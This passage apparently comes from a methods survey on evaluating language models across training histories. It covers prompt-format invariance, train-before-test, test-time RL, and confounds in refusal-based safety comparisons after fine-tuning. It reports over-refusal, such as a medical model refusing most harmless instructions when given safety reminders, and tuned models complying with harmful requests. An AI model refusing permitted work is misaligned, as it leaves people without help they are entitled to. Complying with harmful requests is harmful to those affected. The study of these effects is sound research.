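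Comparing each base model with its own tuned version largely cancels out whatever the two inherited from pretraining. *SkillEval* (2026) compared 81 such pairs on a large set of estimated skills. The tuned models were more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36, and the largest average gain was on IFEval, a test of following instructions. These comparisons do not isolate the causal effect of tuning, as the paper notes. Pairs within a family are also still related, so an evaluator who estimates uncertainty by resampling should draw whole families. Lin adds that the usual corrections for clustered data are unreliable with few clusters, and asks researchers to report how many they have.

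Tuned and base models are also hard to match on ability when their scores don't overlap. If all the tuned models score above 65% and all the base models below 50%, no stratum contains both, and any match depends on extrapolation. Adding small tuned models and large base models may produce some overlap, although the matched models then differ in size as well as training. A crossed design avoids matching across groups, but it also needs scores away from 0% and 100%, because format effects are hard to detect near those limits.

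Researchers also have to limit the false flags that come from testing hundreds of items. The cross-language study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. Stewart and colleagues used a stricter rule. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged only real items whose statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums. This keeps the chance of even one false flag near 5%, provided the real models behave as independently as the simulated ones.

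With that rule, Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 items when they matched models on the overall HarmBench score, but only one flag remained when they matched separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The overall score may have mixed several abilities and produced false DIF. But a narrower score also absorbs any real difference between the companies that affects a whole category, just as estimated ability absorbs a uniform format penalty. Stewart and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out such differences.

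### Low reliability or a failure of invariance?

Researchers disagree about whether variation across prompts is a failure of measurement invariance. Many treat it as low reliability, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing give different results. On this view, two prompts with the same meaning are like two versions of an exam, and a model is one person who takes both. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as an individual and describes earlier studies that checked reliability with alternate forms and shuffled options. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats different prompts for an LLM judge as test items and leaves DIF to future work on other biases.

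Sensitivity to prompt format is arguably not a failure of invariance, because invariance concerns groups of test-takers and changing a prompt does not create a new test-taker. The natural remedy is to use more prompts and report the average score or the whole distribution of scores, as *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* does.

By contrast, the dissertation that introduced PrismEval argues that variation across prompts closely resembles DIF, and it treats each prompt configuration as a group. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) likewise treats sensitivity to small changes in the input as a source of systematic bias in measured performance. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not bias. If a model's score varies randomly between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 20 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If chat format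 always lowers the model's score by 20 points, an average over 20 chat prompts still understates its knowledge by 20 points.

Lin's position lies between the two. He lists agreement between equivalent prompts under reliability. He says that invariance doesn't apply to a study of a single model but may become necessary once researchers compare several models or different populations of prompts.

Whether prompt format can be held constant across training histories depends on whether the model-by-format effects follow training history. Prompt effects that vary haphazardly from model to model behave much like random error. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* found no shared preference among MMLU templates, which fits that description. The paper also varied the prompt given to an LLM judge. Some templates produced higher scores for all four judged models, but the ranking still changed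 in 36% of the templates. Using more prompts would help in both cases.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, switching from plain text to a chat template lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5 base models far more than those of their tuned versions. If the score is supposed to measure mathematical ability, differences this consistent are a failure of invariance. Averaging over more chat templates would probably leave most of the gap.

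## Training every model on the task before testing it

If some models score higher because they have trained more on the task, an evaluator can give every model the same training on it before testing. Researchers call this train-before-test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

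### Unequal practice

Developers often use their knowledge of common tests when they train a model, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". This is different from training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is wrong. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, for example, added instruction data to pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data by checking how it affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

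Outsiders usually can't find out how much training a model has had on a task. Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) that third parties can't directly measure even how many test questions were in a model's training data, because they have no access to that data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare older and newer models that had used equal amounts of computing in pretraining, they fitted this equation:

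accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer

C is pretraining computation, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Below the threshold c, accuracy is at chance, and above it, accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the difference in accuracy between newer and older models at equal computation.

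The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gaps between them almost disappeared.

The researchers also checked whether the method could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the task data, compared them with the originals, and then gave both groups the same further training.

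| Gap at equal computation (points) | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage on multiple-choice tests seems to have come from skill with the format, so it doesn't show that they knew more. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by the likelihood of each option's text, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. After all the models had equal practice on multiple-choice questions, the gaps fell to 1.4 and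 0.9 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU also shrank the gap on that test to less than a point.

However, the practice questions have to resemble the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, equal training only reduced the gap from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice with letters beyond D. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap after training was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. A gap of 1.3 points also remained on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, possibly because they contain far more typeset equations than the practice problems did.

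Giving every model the same amount of extra training on a task does not equalize their total training on it. A model already trained on a million similar questions is still ahead of one trained on none, even after both are trained on another 100,000. The method works only if the benefit of this training levels off and the evaluator trains each model long enough to reach that point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and take the fact that older models caught up as some evidence for it.

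### Rankings after equal training

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 trained models.

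The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If ties are ignored, two benchmarks on average ordered about 24% of model pairs differently before training and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised the average only to 0.61.

Some of the largest changes in rank involved instruction-tuned models. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its instruction-tuned version ranked 24th. After equal training on the task, they ranked 3rd and 4th. The instruction-tuned version may have lost points at first for how it phrased its answers.

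Larger models tend to win on every benchmark, which makes agreement between rankings weaker evidence of fairness. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau was only 0.19 before training and 0.28 after it, so an evaluator choosing between models of similar size can't rely on one benchmark's ranking to hold on another. The researchers excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training, which may have made the method look somewhat more effective.

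An evaluator who gives every model the same training on the task must still choose a prompt format. Zhang and colleagues trained each instruction-tuned model both with and without its chat template and kept whichever version did better on validation questions.

### Practice with one labeled example

Supervised fine-tuning requires a suitable set of questions with answers, and many benchmarks don't have one. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that usually needs only one labeled example. On MATH-500, it works like this:

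1. The evaluator picks one easy question at random and gives the program its correct answer.
2. The model writes 32 responses to that question. Correct responses earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The model repeats this 100 times.
3. The model moves on to the remaining test questions, whose correct answers the program does not use. It again writes 32 responses to each, and the program rewards those that match the most common answer. This stage has 300 steps of four questions each, so the model sees each question two or three times.
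4. The evaluator scores 32 new responses to each question against the correct answers and reports the average.

The labeled example mainly teaches the model the form of the task. The model then trains on all the test questions, without labels, through reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. Wang and Heckel took this second stage from *TTRL* (2025), which introduced the method.

The most common answer can be wrong. If 14 of the 32 responses give 12 as the answer and 10 give 15, the program rewards 12 even if 15 is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then gain votes from round to round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the most common answer may reflect a systematic error, especially on complex reasoning tasks. According to *On the Reliability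 of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when these votes are reliable.

When Wang and Heckel skipped the labeled example and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on clinical cases with the majority vote alone, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among the four possible diagnoses. Majority voting is also poorly suited to tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look different.

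When the method works, its results resemble those of supervised training. The correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K, the method took about two hours in all, while supervised training and testing took more than ten. Testing the model directly took 19 minutes.

Wang and Heckel argue that their method is more stable, too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point across three random choices of the labeled example. The variation between datasets is a good reason to distrust a supervised result based on only one. But the comparison is uneven, because the four datasets came from different sources,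 while the three runs of the new method all trained on nearly the same MATH-500 questions.

### Gains that shrank and one that lasted

Wang and Heckel used the method to examine how much earlier training had improved models' reasoning. They collected published scores for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other teams had trained further for mathematics. The further-trained versions outscored the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had been trained on the task, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the others. The 1.5-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern.

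The 27-point figure is hard to interpret because the scores before alignment came from the original papers, while those after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. They took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, who had found that it depended heavily on the template. Some of the gap may have closed because one team tested all the models the same way. To separate this from the effect of practice, an evaluator would have to test every model before and after alignment with the same prompt and answer extractor.

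The same question applies to the results for a Llama model. The parent is Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA, and Oat-Zero-3B is that model after further reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Published score | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Parent model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Oat-Zero's lead | 49.4 | 5.8 |

Most of the change came from the parent's improvement, but Oat-Zero's score also fell by 3.7 points. Either the testing conditions differed or the extra training slightly harmed a model that was already well prepared. The parent's score of 0.6% looks more like a failure to answer in the required format than a complete lack of mathematical ability.

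DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead after alignment. Its developers had trained it on responses written by a much stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can add reasoning ability that practice on the task does not provide. The lead also shows that their procedure does not make all models perform equally well.

They then applied the method to MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of clinical cases that has no training set. The model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and names one of four diagnoses. They used four labeled cases, one for each diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, below chance, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B-it's rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B became about as accurate as the doctors in an earlier study.

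The paper describes the models in this experiment as base models, although MedGemma-3-4B-it has had both medical training and instruction tuning. Its 17-point gain suggests that even this training had not fully prepared it for the task. The comparison with doctors covers only the version of the test that supplies all the information at once. Wang and Heckel did not try the version in which the model has to decide which examinations and tests to request.

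### Ability revealed or ability taught

Wang and Heckel conclude that the base models already had largely the same reasoning ability as their further-trained versions. Equal scores after practice fit that conclusion, but they would also result if practice had taught the base models what the others had learned earlier.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, which created an advantage and then removed it, has the same limit. It shows that equal training can cancel the benefit of earlier training on similar data, but not whether that benefit was familiarity with the format or real skill. For MMLU, removing the list of options provided separate evidence that the benefit was mostly familiarity with the format. There was no such check for GSM8K, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems could easily teach a model some mathematics.

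A model trained on the test questions might simply learn their answers. Wang and Heckel checked for this by splitting MATH-500 in half. They trained models on 250 questions and tested them on the other 250, where the models did almost as well as on the first half. This is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on training on the same questions.

The check doesn't show whether the practice revealed an ability or taught one, because a newly learned skill would also carry over to the second half. It also can't rule out memorization from pretraining. Both halves come from MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues had shown that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized many of its problems. Practice might have made the memorized answers easier to retrieve. Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was also small on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5-Math's release. However,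 AIME 2025 has only 30 questions.

Other evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues' results for two other trained models support the view that the ability was already there, since the base models could already reach every newly solved question. But *TTRL* reports that majority-vote training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. Such a model has learned more than to give its most common answer reliably, although the correct answers may already have been among its less common ones. When Wang and Heckel tested the stages separately on MATH-500, the majority vote alone also helped more than the single labeled example alone, whereas one example might have been enough if the base model had needed only to learn the required format.

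An evaluator could learn more by recording which questions each model can answer correctly at least once in many attempts before any training on the task. As a control, the evaluator could also train a copy of the base model on very easy questions in the same format. If that copy also catches up, unfamiliarity with the format probably held the base model back.

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether training on the task revealed a model's ability or taught it. If a few hours of this training give the base model the same score as an expensive further-trained version, a team that plans to adapt a model anyway has little reason to pay for the expensive one. The distinction does matter when a developer claims that a training stage gave the model a new ability.

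### Why the method doesn't suit propensities

Train-before-test measures what a model can do after training on the task. Zhang and colleagues call this the model's potential, and they recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready to deploy. If an evaluator wants to measure a propensity, the extra training can change it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model admits it is unsure. On one question, 18 of its 32 responses give the answer B and 14 decline to answer. Majority-vote training rewards the 18 B responses and makes declining less likely. After a few hundred steps, the model may hardly ever decline, and its score will mostly reflect this added training. Supervised practice can have the same effect if every example in the data ends with a definite answer. Fine-tuning can also change how safely a model behaves, even when the data have nothing to do with safety.

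Giving every model the same training on the task doesn't solve the prompt format problem, because the training can change the behavior being measured. Two models that differed in how readily they admitted uncertainty might behave alike afterwards, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that they had always been alike. The evaluator should therefore measure the propensity in the original models. A trained copy can still show whether a model that never displays a behavior is capable of it.

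## What goes wrong when safety is compared across training histories

An evaluator who measures a propensity in the original models, without extra training, still has to choose a prompt. Most published safety comparisons measure refusal. The evaluator sends a model several hundred requests for help with something harmful, and a judge, usually another language model, decides which replies are harmful or compliant. Researchers have often reported that a chat model becomes less safe after tuning on harmless material such as school mathematics. There is good evidence of a real loss in some cases, but in others much of the change comes from the prompt, the judge or the choice of requests.

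### Why refusal is harder to compare than accuracy

Searching for the highest-scoring prompt makes sense when measuring accuracy but not refusal, because a prompt that tells the model to decline everything earns a perfect safety score while making the model useless. An evaluator can instead search for the prompt that elicits the most harmful responses, but this measures what a determined attacker could obtain and is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

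To catch models that refuse too much, evaluators often add harmless questions that sound alarming, such as where to shoot a good photo. This gives each model two scores. If one model refuses more of the harmful requests and the other answers more of the harmless ones, the evaluator has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

Refusal can also depend on the chat format used in training. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, sent 400 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. Replies rated 5 made up 11.75% of the total with a plain-text prompt, 2.75% with the model's chat markers, and 0% when the researchers also added Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe. An evaluator who tests a chat model in completion format, to be fair to a base model, may therefore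 get harmful replies that the model would have refused to give in its chat format.

Worked examples cause a different problem in safety tests, because they can show the model the behavior the test is meant to measure. In knowledge tests, they mainly show it how to lay out an answer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, gave base models a prompt with five example exchanges, two of which showed an assistant responding to a safety-related request. They wrote three versions of those two responses: a bare refusal, an explanation of the danger without a refusal, and both together. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of safe questions that sound alarming.

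| Content of the two safety examples | Harmful requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Safe but alarming questions (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 6%, 1% | 58%, 65% |
| Explanation only | 6%, 6% | 81%, 84% |
| Refusal and explanation | 4%, 3% | 52%, 65% |

This base model had no instruction tuning, yet it complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests. Much of that caution probably came from the prompt, although the experiment did not include a version without the safety examples. Rewording two examples raised its compliance on XSTest from 52% to 81%. An evaluator who adds examples to help a base model recognise the task therefore partly determines its safety score. Leaving refusals out of the examples isn't neutral either, because the prompt then shows an assistant that always helps.

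### The template used in tuning and the template used in testing

The main experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how much a template can change a comparison between tuned models. They tuned copies of Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a different template for each copy, and then tested every copy with every template. They repeated the tuning with three random seeds. One template contained only the chat markers, another put a standard instruction from the Alpaca project inside the markers, and a third added Meta's safety prompt.

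| Replies rated most harmful (%) | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca instruction | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Tuned with plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Tuned with Alpaca instruction | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Tuned with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

The three tuned models were equally good at mathematics, each solving about 33% of the problems in its own template, but their safety ranking depends on the template used in the test. When all three get the plain chat template, the model tuned with the safety prompt looks safest. When all three get the safety prompt, that same model looks by far the least safe. When each gets the template it was tuned with, the model tuned with plain chat looks safest. Switching the test template from plain chat to the safety prompt changes the gap between the plain-chat and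 safety-prompt models by (11.00 − 6.83) − (1.08 − 18.08), or about 21 points, which is the format-by-model interaction.

The researchers recommended that developers tune without a safety prompt and add one when people use the model. This kept the harmful rate near 1% and preserved most of the gain in mathematics. They concluded that a tuned model is much less safe on inputs that look like its tuning data. So the native format, often the fairest choice for accuracy, can expose the largest loss of safety.

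With GPT-3.5 Turbo, even the direction of the change depended on the test template. After tuning with plain chat, the harmful rate fell from 27.25% to 22.75% when tested with plain chat, a drop small enough to be chance, but rose from 0.75% to 4.50% when tested with the safety prompt.

Later work suggests that a safety prompt helps much less when a model rarely refuses without it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) took the 17 least safe of the 72 models they tested and surrounded each request with reminders to behave responsibly. The average rate of unethical responses fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But one medical model, MedGemma-4B, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions with the reminders, up from 7.0% without them. If an evaluator had included those reminders in a shared prompt and tested only harmful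 requests, any improvement in MedGemma's score could have come from refusing almost everything.

### One-letter replies marked as harmful

Tuning can also damage a model's ability to hold a conversation, and a safety judge may mistake the damage for harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, started from four instruction-tuned parents: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They tuned each one separately on five harmless datasets:

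- Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers;
- GSM8K, with worked solutions;
- Science10k, science questions with written reasoning;
- ARC, school science questions answered with a single letter;
- BoolQ, questions about a passage answered with "True" or "False".

For every pair of parent and dataset, they tried four settings of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights to save compute. Each run made five passes through the data, and they tested the model after each pass. They argue that many earlier studies picked such settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would pick the ones that give the best accuracy on the task.

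The safety test combined 1,840 questions from four sources: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the evaluation part of BeaverTails, 500 clearly malicious ones from another part of BeaverTails, and the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checked whether each reply was harmful, and a second judge, supplied with SORRY-Bench, checked whether it complied with the request. The table shows Llama Guard's results for the tuned models with the highest accuracy on their own task.

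| Replies marked harmful (%) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Tuned on GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Tuned on Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Tuned on ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Tuned on BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

When the researchers read the replies, they found that models tuned on ARC and BoolQ often answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and that Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. For example, it marked a Llama model tuned on BoolQ as unsafe for replying "FALSE" to a request for help with concealing a crime, although the reply gave no help. The researchers suggest that these exchanges were unlike anything in Llama Guard's training data. This may partly explain why both Qwen models seemed far more dangerous after tuning on ARC.

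A low score from such a model is no better evidence of safety than the 48.7% rate is of danger. Tuning on BoolQ lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 27.0% to 5.2%, but the same problem applies if that model was also answering in single words.

The researchers used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure the perplexity of replies and detect incoherent ones. Among the tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, higher perplexity was associated with a higher harmful rate. They recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score. It is a useful warning sign, but it can't catch fluent replies that are irrelevant to the question, so someone still has to read a sample of the replies.

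On GSM8K and Science10k, where models learn to write out full solutions, most of the apparent damage disappears. None of the eight tuned models was more than 2 points worse than its parent, and Qwen3-4B improved by 13 to 19 points. Part of the reason may be that harmful rates tended to rise during the first two training passes and fall later, while the most accurate models usually came from the last passes. The researchers could not explain why the rates rose and then fell.

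The paper does not report the chat template or system prompt for the safety questions, so a mismatch between the tuning and testing templates may have contributed to some of these changes. Such a mismatch would not change the finding about one-letter replies, because a lone letter gives no harmful help. However, a letter can be a harmful answer if the question lists several options and asks the model to choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the tuning task because that is closer to how people will use such a model.

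Judging errors of this kind can also make a method for protecting safety look more effective than it is. The study tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the tuned weights to stay closer to the direction in which safety training moved them. For Qwen3-4B tuned on ARC, the most accurate SafeLoRA version had a harmful rate of 5.8%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary tuning. But SafeLoRA also reduced the incoherence, so much of this improvement may come from replies that the judge could now assess properly. On Science10k, where the models wrote full answers, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen3-8B had a higher harmful rate than ordinary tuning, at 9.7% compared with 5.7%.

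### When the benchmark or the judge changes the conclusion

Even when replies are coherent, the choice of requests can determine whether tuning looks harmful. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies much less often than its parent on SORRY-Bench, but more often on the malicious questions from BeaverTails. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues tuned and tested a model with plain chat, 0.26% of its replies received the most harmful rating on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, compared with 11.00% on their own set, which they built from categories that tuned models often fail.

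Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared judges using the models tuned on Alpaca, because those models write ordinary sentences. Compliance was generally more common than harm, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes, its replies became less harmful according to Llama Guard but more compliant according to the SORRY-Bench judge. The two measures agreed better for larger models. The researchers suspect that smaller models write less coherently, which confuses the judges.

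The two judges would probably also treat one-letter replies differently. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether a reply contains content that directly helps with the request. A single letter doesn't, so incoherence would tend to make a tuned model look safer under that judge. An evaluator therefore can't assume that broken replies always shift the score in the same direction.

### Random seeds, temperature and the starting model

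A difference between two tuned models may also be smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, using 14,624 examples from each and no safety-related questions. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, and measured how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

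In the most extreme case, Llama models tuned on Dolly for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models with the same data and settings. A researcher who tuned one model on each of two datasets and found a 9-point gap could not tell whether the data caused it.

Testing the same tuned model again also changed the result. The researchers ran one model for each combination of parent model and dataset five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary. Scores generally varied more after tuning than before it. One model scolded the user for a hateful request in one run and wrote the hateful text in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. If an evaluator tests each model at its developer's recommended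 temperature, part of the gap between models' scores can come from the difference in temperature.

The number of fulfilled requests also doesn't show how toxic the replies were. When asked for insults, a tuned Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy that scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity, while a tuned Mistral model produced a list of abuse that scored 0.90. The judge counted both requests as fulfilled.

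All four combinations of model and dataset became much more compliant than their starting models, at both temperatures. But it isn't clear whether the starting models were instruction-tuned. Fraser and colleagues say they were, but the model pages they link to lack the word "Instruct" that Meta and Mistral put in the names of their instruction-tuned versions. If they were base models, part of the rise may have nothing to do with lost safety training. A base model may respond to a harmful request by continuing the text, which the judge counts as a failure to comply. Alpaca and Dolly would then teach it to answer requests in general, including harmful ones, and the rise in compliance would partly reflect a low baseline, as a gain in accuracy can.

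One experiment tested whether the tuning procedure itself makes a model less safe. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness scores were much lower than after tuning on the original answers, so the procedure alone was not the main cause. The researchers attribute the loss of safety to the content or format of the new data. The result would look similar if they had started with a base model, because its own answers would teach it little about how to respond to a request.

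Closed models add a further complication because an outsider can't separate the effect of the tuning data from the effect of any safeguards the company adds. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after tuning on the same kind of data. According to OpenAI's log, the company had run its own safety checks on the tuned model, and the researchers suspected that it had added safeguards.

### Medical models

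Developers of medical models mostly aim for higher accuracy, but many of these models don't achieve it once each model gets a suitable prompt. Studies disagree on whether medical tuning also makes a model less safe.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest loss in safety. The researchers tested 22 models on 2,345 conversations in Japanese, based on the ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. In each conversation, the user starts with a harmless question and makes an unethical request by the third turn. Two language models rated every reply from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Two of the medical models, both called II-Medical, were built from general Qwen3 models.

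| Average safety score | Qwen3 parent | II-Medical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

With more than 7,000 replies from each model, these differences are very unlikely to be sampling error, but prompt format could still explain part of them. The paper reports no system prompt, chat template or thinking setting, so readers can't tell whether each pair of models received the same input or whether that input suited both.

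Some other results make a format problem plausible. The researchers gave the models questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination, asking for answers in JSON and limiting each response to 2,048 tokens. II-Medical-8B got only 39% right, and the medical models mostly did worse than general models of similar size. The researchers suggest that medical tuning may have damaged both safety and medical reasoning. But II-Medical-8B is a reasoning model, so it may have run out of tokens or failed to answer in JSON, and an unsuitable setup could have lowered its safety score too.

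The scoring rubric also mixes safety with ability. To earn 9 or 10 points, a reply has to point out subtle ethical problems and propose detailed, practical solutions. A model that refuses briefly or writes clumsy Japanese could lose points without doing anything dangerous. Three people checked 327 replies, and their ratings correlated well with the judges' (0.80) but differed by 1.5 points on average. Averaging over thousands of replies would not remove a consistent bias against one model's style, and 15 checked replies per model are too few to detect it.

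Two other findings suggest that the weakness is real. The medical models' scores dropped sharply in later turns, whereas a model that couldn't handle the format at all should have done badly from the start. All six medical models also had lower safety scores in English than in Japanese, so Japanese was not the main reason for their poor results. However, the English test did not include their parent models, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from medical tuning.

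Nakao and Takemoto found no general effect of medical training on safety in either direction. They asked 72 models to control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the ethical principles of the American Medical Association. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones. On average, the medical versions violated the principles less often than the general ones, by 3.4 percentage points, but only 7 of the 14 improved and the difference was not significant (p = 0.451).

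| Family of medical models | Violations compared with the general model |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Fewer |
| Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, Aloe | More |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | More |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | Fewer |

An average near zero can therefore hide real effects that cancel out. The differences between families may come from what each developer put into the training data, although the study did not test this.

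The prompts in this study are better documented. Every model got a system prompt that described the robot's role, its 11 skills and the room, and had to either refuse or reply with an action in JSON. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but they don't say how they handled each model's chat template. The shared format removes some differences between the models, but it may not suit a medical model and its general counterpart equally well. If medical tuning made a model worse at writing valid JSON, it might carry out fewer harmful actions because it carried out fewer actions overall. The researchers also tested harmless instructions, but they counted only explicit refusals as over-refusal, so this check could miss failed attempts to help.

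The pairs may also differ in chat and safety training if a developer started from a base model and the study compared the result with the instruction-tuned version.

A smaller experiment by Lyu and colleagues avoids most of these uncertainties. They tuned Llama 2-Chat on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, and recorded the template at each stage. The share of the most harmful replies fell from 4.50% to 3.05% when they used plain chat for both tuning and testing, but rose from 1.05% to 3.75% when they used the safety prompt for both. The same medical data thus appeared to improve or reduce safety depending on the template, though both changes were small.

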